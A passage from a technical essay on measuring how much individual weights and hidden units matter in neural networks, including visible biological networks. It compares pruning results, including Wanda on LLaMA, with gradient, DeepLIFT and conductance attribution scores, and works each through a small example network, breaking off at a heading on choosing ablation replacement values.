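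The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a change in a unit's total (its weighted inputs plus bias) hardly changes its activation there. The bias of 13.12 in Beck's demonstration weights saturated a unit in this way. A large weight can also saturate a unit by itself. Suppose an input ranges from 1 to 2. With a weight of 0.5 and no bias, the unit's activation goes from 0.62 to 0.73. With a weight of 10, the total goes from 10 to 20 and the activation from 0.99995 to almost exactly 1. The edge with twenty times the weight has about 1/2,400 of the effect.

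### Cancellation between paths

Suppose we add a fourth input to the example network, x4, which is also 0 or 1. It feeds two new hidden units, P and Q, through edges of weight 10, and the output adds P and subtracts 0.99·Q. Switching x4 on changes y by 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a fifth of the effect of x3, even though x4 has by far the largest edges. Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept also ranks x4 first, with 36% against 27% each for x1 and x2 and 9% for x3. The summed path product gives the correct effect of 0.1 here because P and Q are always on together.

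The edge from x4 to P is still important, though. If we deleted it and kept the edge to Q, switching x4 on would change y by −9.9 instead of 0.1. An edge can be important even when its input has little overall effect, so a ranking of edges can't simply be read as a ranking of genes. In a structured network, a gene that belongs to two overlapping gene sets also has two routes to the output, and the mask doesn't prevent training from giving them large weights with opposite signs.

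### Deleting weights and measuring the damage

These calculations use invented weights, so they show what can happen but not how often. The best evidence about real networks comes from pruning, in which engineers set some weights to zero, usually to make a network smaller or faster. If small weights always had small effects, zeroing the smallest ones would do the least damage.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, were among the first to argue that it doesn't. They accepted that, other things being equal, small weights matter least, and that deleting them is a reasonable way to begin. But they defined a weight's saliency as the increase in the training error when the weight is deleted, and they wanted to estimate it without testing every weight separately. Near the end of training, the error as a function of one weight looks like the bottom of a bowl. There is no slope,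 so moving the weight by a small amount d raises the error by about ½hd², where h is the curvature, or how steeply the bowl rises. Deleting a weight of size u moves it by u, which gives

saliency = ½ · h · u²

Ranking by magnitude treats h as the same for every weight. But h is the squared activation of the sending unit multiplied by the curvature of the error with respect to the receiving unit's total input, averaged over the data. A weight therefore has low saliency if the sending unit's activation is nearly always close to zero, or if the receiving unit is inactive or saturated.

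The formula also gives the same saliency after rescaling. Let the error be the average squared difference from the example network's original output. For the edge from x3 to h3, u is 1 and h is 0.25, so the saliency is 0.125. In the rescaled network, u is 100 and h is 10,000 times smaller, so the saliency is still 0.125. This matches the error from deleting the edge, which lowers y by 0.5 in half of all cases and so gives an average squared difference of half of 0.5², or 0.125.

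Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits, mostly from zip codes, with 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. Deleting them at random raised it so much that the results didn't fit on the same graph. Magnitude is therefore quite informative, but less so than saliency. The saliency formula adds up the damage from each deletion as though the weights were independent, and its predictions held only until about 800 weights were gone.

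Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, removed the assumption of independence, and their method also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. Their clearest example is a network with nine weights that had learned the same function as the staircase lamp. Ranking by magnitude, ranking by saliency and their method each picked a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by their method could still compute the function, even after the other two were retrained. When they repeated the test from other starting weights, magnitude and saliency sometimes led to the correct choice, but only their method always did. The network is very small and has hardly any weights to spare, so it probably exaggerates how often ranking by magnitude picks the wrong weight.

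Large language models have plenty of weights to spare, and magnitude does badly there as well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, begin with a unit that has just two inputs. To put numbers on it, let the weights be 0.1 and 1, and let the typical sizes of the inputs be 100 and 1. The small weight contributes about 10 and the large one about 1, so we should delete the large one. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, in models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few hidden activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. Their method, Wanda, therefore scores each weight by

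|weight| × norm of the activations it multiplies

and deletes the lowest-scoring weights into each unit. In a ReLU network this ranking survives rescaling. Rescaling the sending unit leaves the product the same, while rescaling the receiving unit multiplies all the scores in its group by the same number.

Researchers deleted half the weights in nearly every layer of Meta's LLaMA models, without retraining, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts the next piece of text about as well as if it were guessing among six equally likely options, so lower is better.

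| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |

The gap is much smaller in the two larger models, where magnitude works fairly well. Wanda needs very little data to do better than magnitude. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of text to estimate the activations, but with a single passage, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.66.

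Another experiment in the Wanda paper pruned LLaMA-7B by magnitude again, but compared each weight only with others that multiply the same activation. Perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86, closing more than four fifths of the gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude and Wanda rank the weights within such a group identically, because the activation is the same for all of them. Most of the damage from magnitude pruning therefore seems to come from comparing weights on activations of different sizes. Ranking all the edges of a visible neural network in one list involves the same kind of comparison.

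More recent comparisons show the same pattern. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B gives a perplexity of 16.00 with magnitude pruning, 6.92 with Wanda and 7.00 with SparseGPT, a method based on Hassibi and Stork's approach. Deleting 60% gives 1,920, 10.79 and 10.20, which means the model pruned by magnitude is useless while the other two still work. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) reports almost the same numbers for magnitude and SparseGPT.

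*Effective Model Pruning* (2025) defends magnitude and attributes the damage to the fixed target of 50%, not to the score. When its method set the number of weights to delete, it deleted about 37% on average, and perplexity after magnitude pruning stayed within about one point of the unpruned models'. This is a fair point for engineers, but deleting fewer weights does less damage under almost any ranking. The result shows that many of the smallest weights are dispensable, which Le Cun and colleagues had already accepted. It doesn't show that the largest weights, which a biologist looks at first, have the largest effects.

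Pruning studies that retrain the network afterwards are less useful here. Asiaee deleted three quarters of the hidden units in one part of a small image model and then retrained it. Accuracy was 85.3% with random selection of the units and 84.6% with selection by magnitude, compared with 84.6% for the unpruned model. Retraining had adjusted the remaining units to work without the deleted ones, so the final accuracy is weak evidence of which deleted units had mattered.

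### How far training evens out the scales

One might reply that no sensible training run would produce edges of 100 and 0.005 in sequence. There is something to this, particularly if training uses weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling h3 by c gives it an incoming weight of c and an outgoing weight of 0.5/c, so its penalty is proportional to

c² + 0.25/c²

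The sum of the squared weights is about 10,000 at c = 100 and 1.25 at c = 1. Its minimum is 1, where both edges are about 0.71. Weight decay therefore pushes the incoming and outgoing weights toward equal size and removes the extreme rescalings.

Weight decay also helps with some of the other problems. A ReLU unit that is never active gets no gradient from the data, so weight decay gradually shrinks its weights towards zero. Weight decay also penalizes large weights that cancel each other, so training tends to replace them with smaller ones. But it makes the choice of measurement units matter more, because an input recorded in small numbers needs large weights, which are penalized more heavily.

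Without weight decay, the scales depend largely on the starting weights. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, explain that two networks related by rescaling compute the same function but generally train differently. They also explain that the rescaling symmetry keeps certain quantities constant during training. For a single ReLU unit trained in very small steps, one such quantity is the sum of its squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If these two sums start far apart, the gap between them therefore remains. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) also finds that rescaling changes how fast the weights on each side of a unit learn. In the example network, after rescaling, the same error produces a change 100 times smaller in the weight of the edge from x3 and 100 times larger in the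 weight of the edge from B to y. Standard starting weights are less uneven, so a factor of 100 is unlikely in practice, but smaller differences are enough to reorder a ranking.

Putting the hidden units on a common scale would still not settle which input ranks first, because there is more than one way to do it. If we balance every hidden unit as weight decay would, without penalizing the biases, the largest edge weight is 1.19 for x1 and x2 and 0.71 for x3. If we instead rescale every unit so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1, much as Gonon and colleagues do for one of their bounds, the largest edge weight is 0.71 for x1 and x2 and 1 for x3. Both conventions are reasonable and leave the function unchanged, but they give opposite rankings.

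Normalisation layers also help make edge weights comparable, but less than one might expect. Batch normalisation, a common type, subtracts the average of a unit's total across a group of examples and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the learned scale, the units have similar ranges, so their outgoing weights are more comparable once we account for that scale. But the size of the incoming weights becomes meaningless. With an incoming weight of 1, the total for h3 is 0 or 1, and with a weight of 100 it is 0 or 100. Both pairs normalise to −1 and 1, so we no longer need to change the outgoing weight to compensate. Language models usually normalise a whole layer together for each piece of text, which controls the overall size of the activations but still allows a few to be far larger than the others.

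Evidence from trained networks also suggests that these repairs are only partial. Hassibi and Stork pruned networks that had been trained with weight decay on three sets of logical rules. They cut the networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 with no loss of accuracy, so weight decay alone had not removed the unneeded weights. However, some of those weights may have been tiny, and the pruning method also adjusted the ones that remained. The LLaMA models provide stronger evidence. Meta trained them with weight decay and normalisation in every block, but deleting the smallest half of the weights still tripled the perplexity of LLaMA-7B.

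## Gradient and small-perturbation scores for hidden units

Weight-based scores leave out how much a unit's activation varies and how the rest of the network responds to it. Both depend on the data, so computing a score that includes them requires running the network on real cases.

### Hidden-unit sensitivity analysis

An early score of this kind came from work on a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes ALVINN, a network that steered the van from camera images. It had one small hidden layer and a row of 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right. Pomerleau first tried to understand the hidden units by drawing their weights. Some units were easy to interpret this way, but others weren't, and the drawings couldn't show how the units worked together. In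 one of the clear cases, the incoming weights traced a road on the left of the image and the outgoing weights favoured left turns.

His alternative has three steps. He gave the network images with the road at many positions and angles and recorded a hidden unit's activation for each one. For every image, he then looked up the weight from that unit to the output unit for the correct steering direction. Finally he multiplied the two:

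contribution = activation × weight to the correct output unit

The hidden units' contributions add up to the correct output unit's total input, excluding its bias. Pomerleau and Touretzky's *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (1993) presented the method at a robotics conference.

The contributions corrected some conclusions drawn from the weights. One unit's weights suggested that it detected left turns, but it also supported driving straight ahead. ALVINN's activations range from −1 to 1, and on straight roads the unit's negative activation multiplied by its negative weight to the correct output gave a positive contribution. In a network with four hidden units, two seemed harmful because their contributions to the correct output were negative for almost every road. Pomerleau then computed their contributions to a wrong output,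 15 places along the row, and found that these two units were crucial for keeping it switched off. A unit's rank therefore depends on the output used to score it, which also matters for a visible neural network that predicts several diseases.

Pomerleau acknowledged that his method needs inputs that vary smoothly along some meaningful dimension, as roads do in position and angle. Gene deletions have no such dimension, although we can still average over the cases in a data set. The method also relies on the weight of a direct edge from the hidden unit to the output. In a network like DCell, most units are several layers away from the output, so we need a substitute for that weight.

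### The raw gradient

The natural replacement is the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, written ∂y/∂u. It is the slope of the output y as the unit's activation u changes, so a small change d in the activation changes the output by about d × ∂y/∂u. As Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, explain, a gradient near zero only tells us that small changes have little influence. They also give a formula for it:

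∂y/∂u = Σ over paths from u to y (product of the local derivatives along the path)

In a ReLU network, the local derivative along an edge is the edge weight if the receiving unit is active and 0 otherwise. The gradient is therefore a summed path product that includes only the active paths. Backpropagation, which training already uses, computes it for every unit in a single backward pass.

In the example network, the gradient is 1 for pathway A, 0.5 for pathway B, 1 for hidden unit h1, and −2 for hidden unit h2. These values are the same for all eight inputs because the network only adds and multiplies by constants after these units.

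The raw gradient, like the weights, changes when a unit is rescaled. If we rescale h3 by 100, the gradient for B falls from 0.5 to 0.005, although the network computes the same function. Multiplying the gradient by the standard deviation of the unit's activation solves this. B's standard deviation is 0.5 before rescaling and 50 after it, so its score is 0.25 in both cases (0.5 × 0.5 and 0.005 × 50). A's score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The square of B's score is 0.0625, the score that Asiaee's formula gave h3, so this is much the same idea. In a deeper network the gradient varies from case to case, so we have to average it in some way before or after multiplying.

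The gradient also sums over all paths from a unit to the output. Du and colleagues show that replacing this sum with a maximum in backpropagation finds the path with the largest product of derivatives, with about the same amount of computation. When all three inputs of the example network are on, the gradient for x1 is 1 − 2 = −1. The path with the largest product is the one through h1, with a value of 1, but the path with the largest absolute product is the one through h2, with a value of −2. For a gene that feeds a dozen processes, the strongest path may be more informative than the total.

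### Knowledge-primed networks

In knowledge-primed neural networks, the structured networks for single-cell data mentioned earlier, the gradient is estimated by experiment. An edge weight describes only the local relation between a unit and the next one, so the developers instead defined a score, the node weight, to measure a unit's importance to the whole network.

To compute it, they added 0.001 to a hidden unit's activation and recorded the predicted probability of each class, such as "stimulated cell". They then subtracted 0.001 from the original activation and recorded the probabilities again. The node weight is the mean difference between the two predictions, divided by 0.002, with any minus sign removed:

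node weight = |mean of p(u + 0.001) − p(u − 0.001)| / 0.002

For B in the example network, with y in place of the probability, this gives 0.001/0.002 = 0.5, which equals the raw gradient. The procedure therefore has the same problem with scale. A change of 0.001 is 5% of the range of a unit whose activation varies between 0.49 and 0.51, but only 0.1% of the range of a unit that varies between 0 and 1. The first unit can get a higher node weight simply because the experiment moves it further relative to its normal variation.

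If a score measures the change in a probability p that comes from a sigmoid, it scales with the sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Cells with predicted probabilities near 0.5 therefore dominate the average. A researcher may want this weighting, but it is easy to overlook.

The developers removed the sign because they considered it largely arbitrary for a hidden unit, and it differs randomly between replicate networks. For sigmoid units, the sign is completely arbitrary. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), we can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then adjust the biases of the next units, to get the same function with the opposite gradient for that unit. ReLU units don't have this exact symmetry, though a retrained network may still use a unit to detect the absence of something whose presence it previously detected. Within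 one trained network, the sign still shows whether raising the unit's activation raises or lowers the prediction.

### Gradient times activation

Another common way to correct for scale is to multiply the gradient by the activation itself:

score of u = u × ∂y/∂u

Pomerleau's contribution is this score, computed with the total input to the correct output unit in place of y. Rescaling doesn't change the score. In a ReLU network, the scores of all the units in a layer add up to the output minus the part due to biases in later layers. When all three inputs of the example network are on, h1 scores 2 × 1 = 2, h2 scores 1 × (−2) = −2 and h3 scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The total is 0.5, which equals y.

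The score implicitly compares every unit's activation with zero, which may be a poor comparison. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) makes this point about inputs. The earlier unit whose activation stays between 4.99 and 5.01 and whose outgoing weight is 20 scores about 100 in every case, even though it hardly distinguishes one case from another.

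The opposite error occurs when a ReLU unit is inactive. Its activation is 0, so gradient times activation gives it a score of 0 whatever its gradient. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network in which a hidden unit normally has an activation of 2 and the output is 0.5. When both inputs change from 0 to −1, the unit switches off and the output falls to 0.1. The unit is entirely responsible for the fall, but its score is 0. This error would be serious in DCell, where deleting a gene might harm the cell by shutting down a process.

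Gradient times input can also jump where an activation function bends. In another example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a ReLU has a bias of −10. Its input gets a score of 0 at 9.99 and 10.01 at 10.01, although the unit's activation rises only from 0 to 0.01. The input's score leaves out the −10 contributed by the bias. A hidden unit's score can jump in the same way when the next unit has such a bias.

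The small-perturbation procedure can fail at a bend too. When only x1 is on in the example network, y is 1 and h2 is exactly at its bend. Lowering x1 by 0.001 reduces y to 0.999. Raising x1 by the same amount also reduces y to 0.999, because h2 becomes active, so the two-sided difference is 0. Most software sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so backpropagation gives a gradient of 1 for the same input. Seven of the eight possible inputs put at least one hidden unit exactly at its bend, because the weights and inputs are whole numbers. Learned weights rarely put a unit exactly at its bend, but units close to a bend are common in ordinary networks.

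Bends seem to distort gradient scores more in some cases than in others. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise two short DNA patterns in simulated sequences. Gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern well enough, and it gave some weak matches too much importance. On handwritten digits, however, it did about as well as a method designed to avoid these jumps.

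### Internal influence

One response to the locality of the gradient is to average it over many inputs. Klas Leino and colleagues defined a family of such scores in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018). To use them, one chooses a layer, an output quantity F and a distribution of inputs. The influence of a unit in that layer is then

influence of u = average of ∂F/∂u over the chosen inputs

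The quantity can be a contrast between outputs instead of a single output. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) gives the example of explaining why a language model chose "is" over "are". It also proves that several popular attribution methods are special cases of this family.

The version called internal influence averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

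internal influence of u = ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂u dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The line may pass through regions where the output still responds to the unit, so a unit can get a positive score even if the output has stopped responding to it at the actual input. But the scores don't sum to any particular quantity, and because they are still gradients, rescaling changes them. In the example network, B's internal influence is 0.5 before rescaling and 0.005 after.

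Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, object that internal influence can also have the wrong sign. Suppose a unit's activation is −x and the output equals the activation. Moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, but the unit's internal influence is +1. I think +1 is correct if the reader wants to know how raising the unit's activation would affect the output, and wrong only as a measure of what the unit contributed to the output's change.

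### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues developed, replaces slopes with whole differences. One chooses a reference input, which plays the same role as a baseline, and runs the network on it to get a reference activation for every unit. Δu is then the unit's actual activation minus its reference activation. DeepLIFT divides the change in the output among the units so that

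Σ contributions of the units in a layer = Δy

DeepLIFT gives each connection a multiplier, which works like a slope over a finite distance. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the edge weight. For a ReLU or a sigmoid, the "Rescale" rule divides the change in the activation by the change in its total input. Multiplying these values along each path from a unit to the output, then adding the results across paths, gives the unit's overall multiplier m. The unit's contribution is m × Δu, where Δu is the change in its activation.

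Suppose all three inputs in the example network are off in the reference case and on in the actual case. The total input to h2 rises from −1 to 1, while its activation rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier of its ReLU is 1/2. The multiplier from x1 to the output is then 1 through h1 and 1/2 × (−2) = −1 through h2, which add up to 0. This is consistent with A being unchanged when x1 and x2 are turned on together. The hidden units h1, h2 and h3 contribute 2, −2 and 0.5, which add up to the actual change of 0.5.

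DeepLIFT also solves the problem of the inactive unit. In the 2016 example, the unit that switched off has a Δu of −2 and receives the full contribution of −0.4. For the ReLU with a bias of −10, an input just above 10 receives a contribution equal to only the tiny rise in activation.

The Rescale rule still has a weakness when one input suppresses another. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), with both references at 0. If i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the output is 1, and the rule credits all of it to i₂ and none to i₁, even though the output would be 0 if i₁ were 0. DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and averages the effect of adding each before and after the other. It gives both inputs 0.5. RevealCancel adds some noise, and for the DNA network Shrikumar and colleagues got cleaner scores by using it only in the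 fully connected layer.

DeepLIFT works through a network unit by unit, so it can give the inputs different contributions in two networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this as a failure of implementation invariance, the requirement that attributions depend only on the function, not on how a network computes it.

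### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), has this invariance for inputs. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the input moves along the line from x′ to x at constant speed in one unit of time, each coordinate changes at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, so the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in the output. The integral of each term in the sum is the attribution for that input, so the attributions add up to the same total.

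The method also gives the same attribution whether a dose is recorded in grams or milligrams, because switching from grams to milligrams makes xᵢ − xᵢ′ 1,000 times larger and the gradient 1,000 times smaller. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this property affine scale invariance.

Conductance extends this to hidden units. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through a unit u:

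conductance of u = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) × (∂u/∂xᵢ) dα

Of the two derivatives, the first measures how the output responds to the unit, and the second measures how the unit responds to the input. A single term of the sum is the part of one input's attribution that passes through the unit. In a visible neural network, these terms could show how much of a gene's attribution passes through each process.

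In the example network, suppose the three inputs rise together in a straight line from the baseline (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). h1 rises from 0 to 2 with an output weight of 1, so its conductance is +2. h2 stays at 0 for the first half of the line and then rises to 1 with a weight of −2, so its conductance is −2. B rises from 0 to 1 with a weight of 0.5, so its conductance is 0.5. Pathway A rises to 1 at the midpoint, when h1 is 1 and h2 is still 0, and then falls back to 0. Its gradient is 1 all along the line, so its conductance is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The conductances of {h1, h2, h3} add up to the output's change of 0.5, as do those of {A, B}. Input x1 contributes +1 through h1 and −1 through h2, a total of 0.

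| Score, all inputs on | h1 | h2 | A | B | B after rescaling h3 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Gradient × standard deviation | 0.71 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Internal influence | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Conductance | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient times activation, DeepLIFT and conductance agree here because the output is a weighted sum of these units and all of them are 0 at the baseline. Each unit's conductance is then its outgoing weight times its change in activation. The methods can differ when there is a nonlinearity between the unit and the output.

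In SparseGO, the conductances of a term's six hidden units can add up to 0 even if each one is large, because positive and negative values cancel. For A's two hidden units, adding up the absolute values instead would give a score of 4. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the signed sum for groups of related units, which preserves completeness. The signed sum is better for explaining a change in the output, but it can hide a process whose units have large, opposing effects.

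Completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output, holds only for a set of units that every path from an input to the output crosses exactly once. This condition needs checking in a network like DCell, where genes can enter at different levels. A broad term carries some of the same signal as the narrower terms below it, so ranking all the terms together counts some of that signal more than once.

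The formula for conductance looks expensive, since it contains a separate derivative for every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their computation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that most of this work is unnecessary. Along the line, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate at which input i changes. Moving the sum inside the integral gives Σᵢ (∂u/∂xᵢ) × (rate of change of xᵢ), which by the chain rule is just the rate at which u itself changes. So

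conductance of u = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂u) × (du/dα) dα

To compute it, one divides the line into steps, runs the network at each step, and adds up

gradient at step k × (activation at step k − activation at step k − 1)

This needs only the ordinary gradients that standard software provides, and each backward pass gives them for a whole layer. Rescaling has no effect because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the activation's changes grow.

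### Saturation and backup pathways

Averaging the gradient along a line helps most when the output has stopped responding to small changes. Suppose a cell grows if either of two processes, P and Q, works, and the network predicts growth as P + Q up to a maximum of 1. When both activations are 1, a small change in either one has no effect, so the raw gradient, the small-perturbation score and gradient times activation are all 0 for both processes, even though P and Q together account for all of the growth. If P and Q rise together from 0 to 1, growth reaches its maximum halfway, and conductance gives each process a score of 0.5.

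That is a sensible division of the credit, but it does not predict that losing one process would have no effect. The small-perturbation score of 0 comes closer. Which score to use depends on whether the goal is to explain why this cell grows or to find a single gene whose loss would stop it.

Saturation at the final output is easier to handle. Suppose a network applies a sigmoid to the sum of two inputs, each with a reference of 0. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, DeepLIFT gives the first a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets 0.25, because the output can't rise any further. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend scoring the sum before the sigmoid, which gives an input of 100 a contribution of 100 in both cases. The same advice applies to the probabilities in knowledge-primed networks.

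### The choice of baseline

The baseline can change a ranking completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image for image networks, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that one can usually find a baseline whose output is near zero. But that doesn't determine the answer. In the example network, the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both give an output of exactly 0. Suppose we want to explain the input (1, 0, 1), where y is 1.5:

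| Baseline | h1 | h2 | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The total includes h1, h2 and B, or equivalently A and B. Starting from the first baseline, A rises because x1 turns on, and the whole rise is attributed to h1. Starting from the second, A rises because x2 turns off, which lowers h1 but removes the suppression from h2. Both accounts are correct, although they give h1's contribution opposite signs.

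Probably the best way to choose a baseline is to decide what one wants to measure differences against, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest. For DCell, the obvious baseline is the yeast cell with no deletions. A network that takes gene activity as input has no obvious baseline, because no cell has every gene silent, and healthy tissue and average tissue can give different rankings. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence. Averaging over many baselines avoids dependence on a single choice, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the attributions then add up to the output minus the mean output at the baselines.

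The mathematical arguments for integrated gradients don't settle the choice of baseline either. Several sets of axioms single out the method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. Conductance has even less support, since Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that it is a natural extension and prove no uniqueness result. Implementation invariance also means less for a hidden unit than for an input, because two networks can compute the same function with entirely different hidden units, so no matching unit exists whose score could stay the same.

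### From single cases to a ranking

These scores mostly describe one case at a time, so ranking hidden units over a whole data set requires averaging the scores. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the conductances averaged over the eight inputs of the example network are 1 for h1, −0.5 for h2 and 0.25 for h3. h2 therefore ranks last by signed value but second by absolute value. A list of "top pathways" sorted by signed value puts the strongest suppressors at the bottom, where readers may miss them.

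The signed average is also zero for every unit in any network if we draw both the case and the baseline at random from the same data. Swapping the two reverses the line between them and changes the sign of every conductance, so each pair has an equally likely counterpart that cancels it. The average of the absolute values is still informative. In the example network, it is 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B.

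The order of averaging and taking the absolute value therefore matters. In knowledge-primed networks, as described, averaging comes first. A unit that raises the predicted probability in half of the cells and lowers it equally in the other half would then have a node weight of 0, although it affects every prediction. Taking absolute values first avoids this, but the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, and random fluctuations accumulate instead of cancelling.

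Cancellation across cases may not be common in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues used about 4,000 sentences to compute conductances in a network that judged film reviews as positive or negative. Almost all of its 256 filters, units that detect a pattern of words, contributed either to positive judgments or to negative ones, so signed and absolute averages would rank most of them by size in much the same way. A network trained on genetic data with many interactions might behave differently.

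Averaging absolute scores still gives a low rank to a process that matters in only a few yeast strains. If such rare effects are important, the largest score over all cases or the average of the top few percent would be more useful.

### Early tests of these scores

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores on a network that classified photographs and on the review network. They took 100 inputs for each one. For the photographs, they chose the ten filters with the highest scores, switched each off separately, and measured the fall in the output for the predicted label. They then computed the correlation between the scores and the measured changes:

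| Score | Photographs | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Because the correlations for activation are low, interpreting DCell by looking for the subsystems with the highest activations may be misleading. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. Internal influence had a negative correlation in the review network for a similar reason, since the score leaves out quantities that were mostly negative there.

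Gradient times activation beat conductance in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because switching off one unit at a time is much like measuring a gradient. Their objection is fair if the aim is to divide a prediction among all the units. But a biologist who wants to know which single process to disable is asking what happens when one unit is switched off, and for that purpose gradient times activation, which takes less computation, did better.

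In a network of more than 5,000 filters, switching off an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance together was enough to change the predicted label of a photograph. When filters were ranked by internal influence, switching off the top ten changed the label for only five of the 100 photographs.

Another test measured whether the scores could identify filters that are useful for a whole class of images. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five labels, such as five kinds of boat or five dog breeds. They selected a few filters by their total score for each label and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Averaged over the four sets, the accuracies were:

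| Score used to select filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance leads clearly with five filters, but with 20 it leads gradient times activation by only about three points. Each set had only about 100 test images, so small differences mean little. The test also measures how useful the filters are to a new classifier, which is not quite the same as how important they are to the original network.

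Shrikumar and colleagues ran a harder test in the same year on a network that recognised handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units in a layer whose activations differed most from the reference, an all-black image, and set them all back to their reference activations at once. The sum of the units' scores served as a prediction of the change in the output. The average errors, in the units of the output, were:

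| Score | First layer | Second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 | 564 s |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457 | 255 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454 | 255 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422 | 146 | 15 s |

Conductance was no more accurate than multiplying one gradient by the difference from the reference, and it took about 40 times as long, though Shrikumar and colleagues thought better programming could make it faster. Using 100 steps instead of ten barely changed its error. Only DeepLIFT's default rules, which include RevealCancel, did noticeably better, mainly in the second layer. Shrikumar and colleagues advise against relying on the simple gradient in general because it fails under saturation. The same digit network had shown little sign of saturation in their earlier work.

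## Removing a hidden unit and measuring the change

Several of these tests judged a score by switching units off and measuring the change in the output. We can also skip the score and rank the units by that change directly. This is ablation, an experiment on the trained network. We choose a unit u and a replacement value r for its activation, run the network again with all the weights unchanged, and record how far the output moves:

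effect of removing u = y(with u set to r) − y(original)

Ablation measures the full effect of changing a unit's activation to the replacement value r, so it includes any curvature or saturation between the two values, which a gradient misses. Rescaling the unit doesn't change the result, provided that r is rescaled with it. However, ablation requires an extra run of the network for every unit in every case, and r has to be chosen.

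### Choosing the replacement

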